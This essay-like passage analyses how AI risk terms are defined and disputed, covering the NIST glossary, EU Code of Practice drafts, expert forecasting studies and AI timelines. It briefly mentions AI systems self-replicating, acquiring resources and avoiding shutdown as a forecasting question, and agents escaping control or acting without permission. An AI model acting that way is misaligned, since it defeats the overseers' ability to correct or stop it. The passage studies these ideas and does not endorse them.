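NIST had published a glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023), that was meant to make people aware of "the multiple meanings of commonly used terms" rather than settle on one. Reva Schwartz also worked on the second edition of the EU–US list, so the same person could see a use for both approaches. A glossary for researchers from many disciplines can include several meanings of a term, but two governments that want to coordinate policy need something closer to a single definition.

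The project began in early 2022 and had about 150 terms by May and about 500 by the autumn. Early feedback then led the team to make room for up to five definitions of each term, along with legal definitions, synonyms and notes. The team searched standards, academic papers and textbooks, and also used journalism, dictionaries and websites. The finished glossary defines 511 terms, 218 of them in at least two ways.

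This method hides the least, because every definition cites a source that the reader can check. But the reader still has to work out whether the definitions of a word differ only in wording or come from professions that would classify the same accident differently. The citations show who wrote each definition, but not how many people use it or whether a contract or law depends on it.

Like silence from commenters, a single definition doesn't prove that people agree on what a term means. Of the 293 terms with only one definition, some probably have an agreed meaning, but for others the team may have found only one suitable source. When the team found no written definition, it sometimes used one for a similar term.

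A long list of definitions does little to help a company decide whether an event is a reportable incident. It is more useful for finding out, before a meeting, that a colleague may mean something else by "robustness". According to its web page, NIST's *Glossary* is still a beta version in spreadsheet form, with a final release to come.

### How discrimination left the mandatory list

None of these glossaries requires a company to do anything. The Code of Practice was harder to draft, because its list of systemic risks would determine what the developers of the most advanced models had to look for. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and they revised the text over nine months with comments from companies, academics and campaigners.

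| Version | Risks on the mandatory list | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Mandatory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Mandatory, but only if illegal |
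| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; manipulation; loss of control | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must consider it but can then drop it |

The law firm DLA Piper listed the six risks in the first draft, and the law firm A&O Shearman reported that signatories would have to base their assessments on that list. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs kept discrimination but limited it to illegal discrimination that did not result from deliberate misuse of a model. They gave the example of a model that passes on a discriminatory pattern to the many products built on it.

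In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, child sexual abuse material and threats to democratic processes. A company had to define an unacceptable level for every risk on the mandatory list, but for an optional risk only if it selected that risk for assessment.

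The names of the risks don't reliably show what changed between drafts. The second draft renamed "loss of control" to "loss of human oversight", and the third restored the original name because commenters had found it clearer. "Manipulation" stayed on the list throughout, but its content changed. The second draft gave large-scale election interference as an example. The third described manipulation as distorting people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm on a large scale, with fraud as one example, and did not mention elections.

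The chairs gave two reasons for shortening the list. They wanted to focus on risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, as the AI Act's definition of systemic risk requires. They also considered some of the omitted risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better, including the AI Act's rules on AI systems, data protection law, and EU laws on online platforms and digital markets. On the optional list, they said they did not want to fix too small a set of risks while so much was uncertain.

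### The people who wrote the law object

Later that month, eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025) complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which they said "was never the intention" of the agreement. They called the reinterpretation dangerous and undemocratic. The signatories came from four political groups in the European Parliament and from the Spanish presidency of the Council, which represents national governments.

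The negotiators argued that the chairs had confused which models the duties apply to with which risks the developers of those models have to assess. They said that advanced capabilities help to determine which models are covered, but that developers have to assess any systemic risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, whether or not it comes from the capabilities that brought the model under the rules.

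The Act's own definition includes the requirement about high-impact capabilities, which is a difficulty for the negotiators. They left that part out when they quoted the definition, and the chairs later called it the definition's "core component". But the negotiators could point to recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, which gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of risks that these models may pose. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Each side therefore has some support in a text that the negotiators wrote, and a court may eventually have to decide between the two readings.

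The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, used the chairs' own test in its reply to them. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research which found that larger models can be more prejudiced against African-American English even as they understand it better. If so, some discrimination grows with a model's capabilities and should pass the chairs' test. A result about one dialect cannot show that discrimination in general works this way, but it is the right kind of evidence because it addresses the chairs' reason and not just the label.

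CDT also disputed that other laws would fill the gap. Suppose a letting agency uses an advanced model to answer emails, and the model gives less helpful replies to people with foreign-sounding names. This system would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act. The EU's law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and its law on digital markets applies only to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, so a rejected tenant could sue. But the tenant would first have to discover the pattern, whereas a mandatory risk assessment would make the developer look for it before anyone was harmed.

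The chairs could answer that the agency is better placed to test its own assistant. CDT replies that the agency may know too little about the model, because the third draft required developers to share only limited information about training data. This disagreement is about who can find the fault most easily, and it can be stated without the term "systemic risk".

One of CDT's arguments depends more on the term "systemic." CDT noted that the first International AI Safety Report treats privacy and environmental risks as systemic, and concluded that the Code was out of step with international opinion. But the Report uses "systemic" for broad social effects of AI, such as lost jobs and concentrated markets. It puts cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, so the Code's best-known systemic risks fall outside the Report's systemic category.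 CDT's point that international experts take privacy seriously would be just as strong without the word.

Yoshua Bengio chaired both the Report and one of the Code's working groups, so the drafters presumably knew that "systemic risk" had two meanings. The glossary in the Code's third draft borrows the Report's definition of "fully open" models and matches its use of "open-weight". But the drafters had to follow the Act's definition of "systemic risk".

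Other critics suspected a political motive. American AI companies had stepped up their lobbying against parts of the Act, and Fortune (2025) reported lawmakers' concern that the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration. The timing is suggestive, but the chairs were independent of the Commission and their legal argument is serious. The drafts include the chairs' reasons, but we can't tell from them whether pressure made those reasons more attractive.

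### What the final Code leaves out

The final version kept the same four mandatory risks. Brando Benifei, the first signatory of the negotiators' letter, nevertheless welcomed the Code, together with fellow member of the European Parliament Michael McNamara. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, they called it a "compromise" and a "first level of protection", but worried about how it would work in practice. Benifei may still have thought the chairs had misread the Act, but preferred an imperfect code to none.

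In a statement published with the final Code, the chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not mention discrimination. Each of the later drafts had included notes on what had changed and why, but the final Code has none. A company that reads it will find four mandatory risks and a longer list to consider, but will not learn that discrimination was mandatory in two drafts, that the chairs regarded some of the risks they removed as serious, or that people who negotiated the Act thought the removal contradicted the Act.

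A company using the longer list may drop discrimination quickly if it assumes that experts judged the risk to be minor. Knowing that the chairs were relying on other laws and on a disputed phrase gives the company more reason to check whether those laws apply to its customers and whether its model discriminates in new ways.

In doubtful cases, the European Commission's final text requires signatories to interpret the list of risks in good faith, taking into account the probability and severity of the harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Considering probability and severity may help, since a company can estimate how many people a biased model would affect. But the chairs and the negotiators read the Act's definition in different ways.

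## What remains in dispute once the words are fixed

Researchers can find out whether people disagree about the world, and not only about how to read a definition, by describing an event precisely and asking how likely it is. This works much like Chalmers's test, because two people can forecast whether the world's population will fall below a million without agreeing on what "catastrophe" means.

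### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results the following year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, who had all previously put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The organisers found the concerned participants through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

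Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks they argued on a private forum and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

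The two groups' forecasts hardly moved. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%). Some of the small convergence had nothing to do with the discussions, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said that governments and the public were responding to AI better than they had expected.

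The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the study cannot show how common such a large gap is. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, which had a wider range of participants, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The study's more informative result is that the gap between its participants remained after two months of discussion about a single definition.

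### A broader catastrophe and a longer period

The participants also forecast less extreme disasters. One question was about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. Other questions covered a group of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Event | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
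|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | About 170 | 20 |
| More than 60% of people killed, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | About 5 | 27 |
| Any of the bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

A broader definition brings the groups closer by one measure and moves them further apart by another. With the date fixed at 2100, it reduces the ratio between their median estimates from about 170 to 5 but widens the gap in percentage points. The ratio matters for whether both sides could support the same policy. A policy that halved the risk of existential catastrophe would remove 10 percentage points of risk for the median concerned participant and 0.06 for the median sceptic. If it halved the risk of any bad outcome by 2100, it would remove 17.5 and 3.8 points, and both might think that worth large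 sacrifices.

The two groups' forecasts look almost the same over a thousand years, but they expect the trouble at different times. The concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% after that. The sceptics' figures were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (These add up to nearly 40%, while the sceptics' median for the whole period was 30%, because medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the total.) Both groups might give the same answer if asked whether AI could eventually be disastrous for humanity, but they would still disagree about whether people alive today are likely to see it.

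The label "sceptic" is also a little misleading. The sceptics put the chance that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in human wellbeing by 2100 at 4%, while the concerned group put it at 2%. Many sceptics considered their own extinction forecasts worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk "is a high risk".

### Why they stayed apart

Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason for the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. But Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that some participants still felt misunderstood, and that people can repeat an argument without appreciating why others find it convincing.

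Near-term predictions explained little of the disagreement either. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 events by 2030 that might change people's minds, and tested 33 of them. The most useful question was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI models could, outside the laboratory, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Yet learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that change would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if METR found no such abilities.

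Even these questions could be read in more than one way. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that, if asked whether an AI would resist being shut down, a worried person might picture a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic might picture one that met the criteria only on a technicality. The two would then be forecasting different events in answer to the same question. This could explain some of their disagreement about what such evidence would prove, but it hardly explains a 20-point gap about the end of civilisation.

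According to Rosenberg and colleagues, longer-term expectations mattered more. Both groups put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 at about 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These are all factual questions, though nobody can check most of the answers yet.

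The two groups had different starting points. Many sceptics thought humanity would die out only if a long list of things went wrong, while many concerned participants thought it would survive only if a long list of things went right. If a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance, its probability is 0.16%. If survival requires four things to go right, each with a 95% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 19%. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' forecasts. Both calculations are sound if the steps are independent, so the dispute is over which description fits.

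The two sides also trusted different evidence. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 researchers would find a theoretical solution to alignment accepted by most people who had thought carefully about it. If that happened, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Sceptics generally wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and doubted theoretical arguments with many steps.

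In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who expects more of the same. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this argument's failure to persuade good forecasters counts heavily against it. The second reader's point is reasonable, but most evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from questions settled within two years, and this question covered 77 years.

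In a related project, AI Conditional Trees, the Institute also used AI experts' forecasts to look for the events that would reveal most about the long-term risk. Like the collaboration, this approach assumes that people can name evidence that would change their minds. If they can't, or if only one side would accept the evidence, more precise questions won't bring the two sides much closer.

### The same extinction in different words

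Small changes in wording can still affect forecasts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Each saw one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
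| Humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet people asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than people asked about AI advances in general. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person answered only one version of the question. Mentioning a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

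The effect is smaller than the medians suggest. The means differ by only about three points, but people tend to answer in round numbers, so a slight shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The more striking disagreement is among people who answered the same question. A mean of 16.2% with a median of 5% implies that half gave 5% or less while others gave very high figures.

The difference was larger when people at a public event at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the first question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 50.5% before the event began, with the median between 40% and 60%. The adapted question added a remark about AI development being "unimpeded", but the difference can't be attributed to that wording because the audience also chose to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered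 more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably.

### Experts who haven't heard the term

Perhaps some experts are unworried because they don't know the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Although 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. The experts who knew least about such concepts were the least worried. Field found that the experts' views fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool people can control, and others saw it as an agent people may be unable to control.

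This doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who already worry have more reason to read about AI safety, and an expert may understand a concept without knowing its name. The sceptics in the Institute's project knew about instrumental convergence, and several discussed it at length, but their median forecast stayed close to one in a thousand. Better explanations might reduce confusion in Field's sample, but they probably wouldn't remove the disagreement.

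A newer survey gave all its respondents the same vocabulary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Each of the 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of experts on average.

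So experts who shared a list of risks still chose different priorities. But their choices of three top concerns do not show why they differ. An expert might leave out cyberattacks because they seem unlikely, or because losing democratic control seems worse. Relying too much on AI and using it unsafely ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity. The study suggests that experts may have weighed factors the severity scale didn't capture, or had risks outside their own field in mind. The severity scores also came only from specialists in each risk, whereas everyone could choose any risk as a top concern. To separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, a survey would have to ask the same people how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.

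### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

Many fairness researchers argue that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its immediate harms or its benefits, and measured their concern about different risks. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the headlines about catastrophic dangers made people more worried about catastrophes without making them less worried about current harms.

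This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so a new fear must displace an old one. But the experiments recorded reactions to only a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. The experiments also can't show whether people would vote for or donate to different causes, since someone can be very worried about two things and still give money to only one.

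The claim about institutions is separate. If a regulator has ten inspectors and sends six to examine the most advanced models, only four are left to audit hiring software, however worried everyone is about discrimination. Joy Buolamwini's complaint about funding and lawmakers makes this kind of claim. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whom *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also cites, similarly argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

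*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the distraction argument step by step. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that faster development then made people worry about extinction. Another step concerns technology executives' prominence in the debate. The paper doubts that talk of extinction made them prominent, but accepts that executives who oppose regulation and propose to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't bear on either step, because both steps involve companies and governments rather than readers of headlines.

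Both sides could therefore accept the experiments and keep their main positions. An alignment researcher can say that warning people about extinction does not make them care less about discrimination, while a fairness researcher can say that public concern has not brought enough money or enforcement. The fairness researcher could also think it unjust that so little is spent on people AI is harming now, even if extinction research took nothing from other work. That dispute is partly about values, which no experiment on distraction could settle.

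### 2027 or 2040

Two forecasts from November 2026 seem to be 13 years apart. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for "full automation".

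A Superhuman AI Researcher and "full automation" are different milestones. The first is reached, roughly, when an AI company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. It concerns only research, while "full automation" could also include office work, cooking and plumbing. The AI Futures forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

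Lifland and colleagues have a second forecast that comes closer to Erdil's, a 35% to 65% chance of "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" before 2028. They describe this in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work, and in another as AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. The difference between "all" and "virtually all" could matter, because the last few tasks could take years to automate. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil insisted that an AI replacement for a remote worker must be able to do "literally everything" people do remotely. Tamay Besiroglu, interviewed with him, said the answer depended on whether the AI had to do everything or only most things.

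Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, have both given odds for an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, that produces, before 2029, AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the probability at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. They therefore disagree by at least 30 percentage points even when they are talking about the same event.

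The difference in dates also made the gap look larger because a median doesn't show how likely someone thinks an event is to happen soon. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance of happening before 2029 could easily have a median of 2040. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the difference in their probabilities is not huge.

The remaining dispute is largely about a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research without more computer chips or much new data, and the improved systems then do the same again. Kokotajlo expects this loop to speed progress up a great deal once AI can do all the research. Erdil accepts that the loop might repeat enough times to produce ten years of progress in six months, but thinks the evidence is too weak to give that more than a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years.

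People who agree on a measurable milestone may still disagree widely about when it will be reached. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and a colleague, Matthew, compared when they expected specific events, such as sustained economic growth above 5% a year. Their timelines for the most important milestones differed by a factor of two or three.

The forecasters also disagree about what to do. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow AI development. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, although he and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a serious plan. The disagreement could come from their different odds, or from different views about when a pause would do the most good. One way to find out would be to ask Erdil what he would recommend if he thought the chance was 50%.

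### Dividing the disagreement

None of these studies produces a percentage for wording, facts and values, but rough judgements are possible.

| Source | Wording | Facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Little of the gap for 2100, though dates and definitions change its size | Most of the gap, including which evidence to trust | Not tested |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | A few percentage points on average | Probably most of the spread among people who answered the same question | Not tested |
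| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Some, if experts know an idea by another name | Whether people can control advanced AI | Not separated from facts |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Probably little, since everyone had one list | A share of unknown size | A share of unknown size |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Hardly any | Whether fear of extinction reduces other fears, which it did not | Not tested |
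| AI Futures Project and Erdil | Much of the apparent 13-year gap | At least 30 percentage points for the same event | Possibly part of the dispute over a pause |

The column for values is nearly empty because most of these researchers asked what will happen rather than what matters most. The forecasting groups also consisted largely of people who already took extinction seriously enough to spend weeks estimating its probability. One sceptic even thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

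Alignment and fairness researchers may disagree more on such questions. A study could give both groups the same budget and the same figures, say a 1% chance of extinction this century and 10,000 people wrongly refused benefits every year, and ask them to divide the money between projects that address the two problems. If they also agreed on what each project would achieve, any remaining difference would be mostly about values.

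## Does a shared vocabulary hide the disputes?

Alignment and fairness researchers might divide the same budget very differently, but a minister who hears both groups ask for "AI safety" could easily assume that one programme will satisfy them. The claim that a shared vocabulary causes harmful mistakes of this kind has four premises:

1. The groups use a word in different senses.
2. The senses follow differences in what the groups believe or value.
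3. A common term removes the sign of the difference but leaves the difference.
4. People then take decisions as if the matter were settled, and someone bears the cost.

Each premise needs its own evidence. If the second is false, for example, a shared definition would remove a nuisance without hiding any important disagreement.

### Do the senses follow beliefs?

Risk terms have different senses, at least on paper, because statutes, standards and company policies would classify the same event differently. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI Security Priorities* that "control" can mean steering AI systems in general or a specific set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence. But a written definition shows what a committee agreed on, and its members may mean something else in conversation. Gekker and colleagues suggest large surveys of how people use the terms.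 These would work best if respondents also sorted cases.

The link to beliefs and values is harder to establish. Bristow and colleagues think alignment and fairness researchers differ in both. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while fairness researchers consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Alignment researchers also tend to want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, whereas fairness researchers prioritize people who already carry most of society's burdens. Either difference could lead someone to prefer a particular meaning of "safety".

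Training, as well as beliefs about AI, could explain why people use the same word in different senses. A risk manager who uses ISO 31000's definition of risk probably learned it on a course, so using it doesn't show what the manager expects from AI. A survey could separate the two explanations by comparing people with the same training. If security researchers who fear a loss of control define "safety" more narrowly than colleagues without that fear, beliefs matter as well as training.

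The evidence is more direct for "safety", because some people explain why they want a particular meaning. In Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, wants one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making banks' AI lend fairly. He suspects that people who work on bias are broadening the vocabulary to end work on preventing extinction. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the word had always been broad and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it.

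Each side accuses the other of changing the word's meaning. Their fields developed separately, so each may be right about the history of one field. They understand each other well enough, so the dispute is over usage, and it seems to follow their priorities. The second premise therefore looks sound for "safety" but doubtful for "risk" as a risk manager uses it.

### What a loose word hides

When a shared term is vague, people can each take it to mean what they want. Deepak P calls AI safety a "no-brainer", because nobody wants AI to be unsafe. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society describes how politicians use the phrase to bring rival camps together, which he thinks is smart politics.

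A speaker can also exploit the ambiguity deliberately. According to Making Science Public's *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (2026), LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", a blend of "gloss" and "gaslighting". A company with 200 people working on stopping jailbreaks could tell a regulator that they all work on safety, knowing that the regulator will take this to mean testing for discrimination.

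Specialists are harder to mislead. Chen published this criticism two weeks after Kamala Harris, in London, proposed a broad definition of AI safety. If the word hides a dispute, it probably hides it from ministers, journalists and voters. Researchers could test this by telling some people only that two groups both want "AI safety", telling others which harms each group means, and then asking everyone how similarly the groups would spend £100 million. The third premise would be well supported if people who saw only the phrase expected much more agreement than the groups actually show.

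### What a single definition hides

When a word has a single shared definition, everyone may know exactly what it means, but people who arrive later may not know that anyone wanted a different one. The final EU Code of Practice, for example, doesn't mention that large-scale discrimination was once on its mandatory list.

Chen takes an example from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and defined their right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made violence by the police look legitimate as long as officers followed procedure. Reformers then worked to modernise the police, and American prisons grew. Hardly anyone could object to protection from lawless violence, but the definition left out people who also feared lawful violence.

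Chen worries that "safe AI" will have a similar effect. Activists could demand audits and risk assessments, but would find it harder to challenge the surveillance and the loss of workers' power that, in Chen's view, make AI profitable. The comparison shows how a definition could narrow a debate, but not how often this happens. American prisons also grew for many reasons besides the wording of a policy.

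Deepak P sees a shift in how EU documents on AI use the word "safety". In the first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, it mostly meant the safety of people, while a European Parliament press release from December 2023 referred to ensuring that AI is safe. Deepak P thinks this shift could give a "veneer" of safety to systems that do harm nobody can see. But a press release is a poor guide to a law, and the Act as adopted still protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Comparing the same articles across successive drafts would be a fairer test.

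### Who bears the cost

The fourth premise needs the most evidence. To support it, someone has to identify a decision that made someone worse off and show that the decision would have been different if the dispute had been visible.

*AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science* by Lazar and Nelson, describes decisions that may have caused such harm. Large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which dealt with harms from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models. People harmed by existing systems may well have lost protection. But companies also cut staff to save money, and their executives may have known exactly which work they were giving up. In that case, the harm came from their priorities, and nobody inside the company was misled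 by the shared word. Internal budget papers would help show whether managers treated one team as a replacement for the other.

A shared vocabulary can also do harm without hiding a dispute. The politicians who objected when discrimination was dropped from the Code's mandatory list knew what was being removed. The dispute is more plausibly hidden from a compliance officer who reads only the final Code. To test that, researchers could give some officers the final list and others the same list with the drafters' reasons, then compare how often each group decides to assess discrimination.

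### Why some people need common terms

Suppose two AI companies each have 300 cases a year in which an agent does something without permission. One reports all 300 as incidents, and the other reports only the 12 that injured someone or damaged property. A regulator who compared the totals would think the first company was 25 times as dangerous, when it had only reported more of its cases. The reports also wouldn't show whether AI agents were becoming safer. A shared definition, even an imperfect one, would be far more useful than two good definitions that differ.

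Laws need common terms too, so that competing companies face the same requirements. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) complains that even "AI" is too broad, and that using it for dozens of technologies makes effective regulation "nearly impossible".

Common terms help engineers avoid harmful misunderstandings. A developer might promise a hospital that it can shut down an AI agent within a minute, meaning that the agent will accept no new tasks. The hospital might assume that the agent will also cancel drug orders already started. Patients could then get the wrong drugs even though the developer kept its promise. Common terms also let institutes in different countries check each other's results, which is part of the case that *Solutions for frontier AI safety* makes for testing AI against "agreed criteria".

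Gekker and colleagues published their agenda for AI security in July 2026. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities at a workshop, and seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. A standard taxonomy ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but wasn't among the ten most important priorities. This makes sense if a taxonomy would help only a little but take very few resources. Gekker and colleagues think that bringing people together to reach even partial agreement would take modest resources.

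The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group, so it can't show how much a taxonomy would help. Other priorities that partly depend on common terms ranked higher. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance, and playbooks for responding to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness. But the most cost-effective priority was an online hub of security resources, and a consistent taxonomy "is not required" for that.

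Gekker and colleagues also take the worry about hidden disputes seriously, and warn that standardising terms too early can suppress useful differences in thinking. They want people who work on terminology to separate misunderstandings from real differences in assumptions or goals, and to document those differences "rather than attempting to eliminate them through terminology alone".

A precise definition can bring a dispute into the open. The AI Act's negotiators objected to the Code's reading of "systemic risk" once a draft made discrimination an optional risk to consider. They would have had nothing to object to in a vague promise to consider all serious risks. This works only if drafts are published while people can still change them, and if the people affected have time to read them.

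### Agreeing on what to do

Vague or incomplete agreement also has defenders. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) asked how a society can have laws when its members disagree about basic values. He answered that people can make "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they settle part of a question and leave the rest open.

People sometimes agree on a general principle but not on what it requires. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. They can also agree on a particular result but not on the deeper reasons for it. One person might want to protect an endangered species because nature matters in itself, and another because the species might provide a medicine. Both can support the same law without settling which of them is right.

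Sunstein accepts that general principles can make a constitution possible, but he is more interested in agreement on particular results. Such agreement lets judges decide cases quickly and without attacking one another's deepest commitments. His work is therefore a better defence of shared rules than of shared words. "AI should be safe" is a general principle that leaves almost everything undecided. A rule that developers must report any break-in by their agents within a week is much more specific. An alignment researcher could support it to learn how agents escape control, a security researcher to warn other targets, and a lawyer to establish who is responsible.

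In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to people who worry about AI's near-term effects and people who worry about its long-term ones. They recommend it where a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. For instance, both groups could support norms on publishing AI research that others might misuse, even if some fear criminals and others fear much more advanced systems.

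Advocates of cooperation fear that politicians will otherwise treat researchers as rival interest groups. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers reduced their field to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 arms control treaty. A few selected cases can't show how much cooperation contributed to success, though these make it look attractive.

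### Vague purposes and strict methods

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early years of a natural history museum in Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to investigate evolution, but he depended on amateur naturalists, a wealthy patron, university administrators and hired field workers, who had their own aims. They could work together because they all cared about things such as California's birds and mammals, which every group recognised but which meant something different to each. Star and Griesemer called these things boundary objects and concluded that consensus "is not necessary for cooperation".

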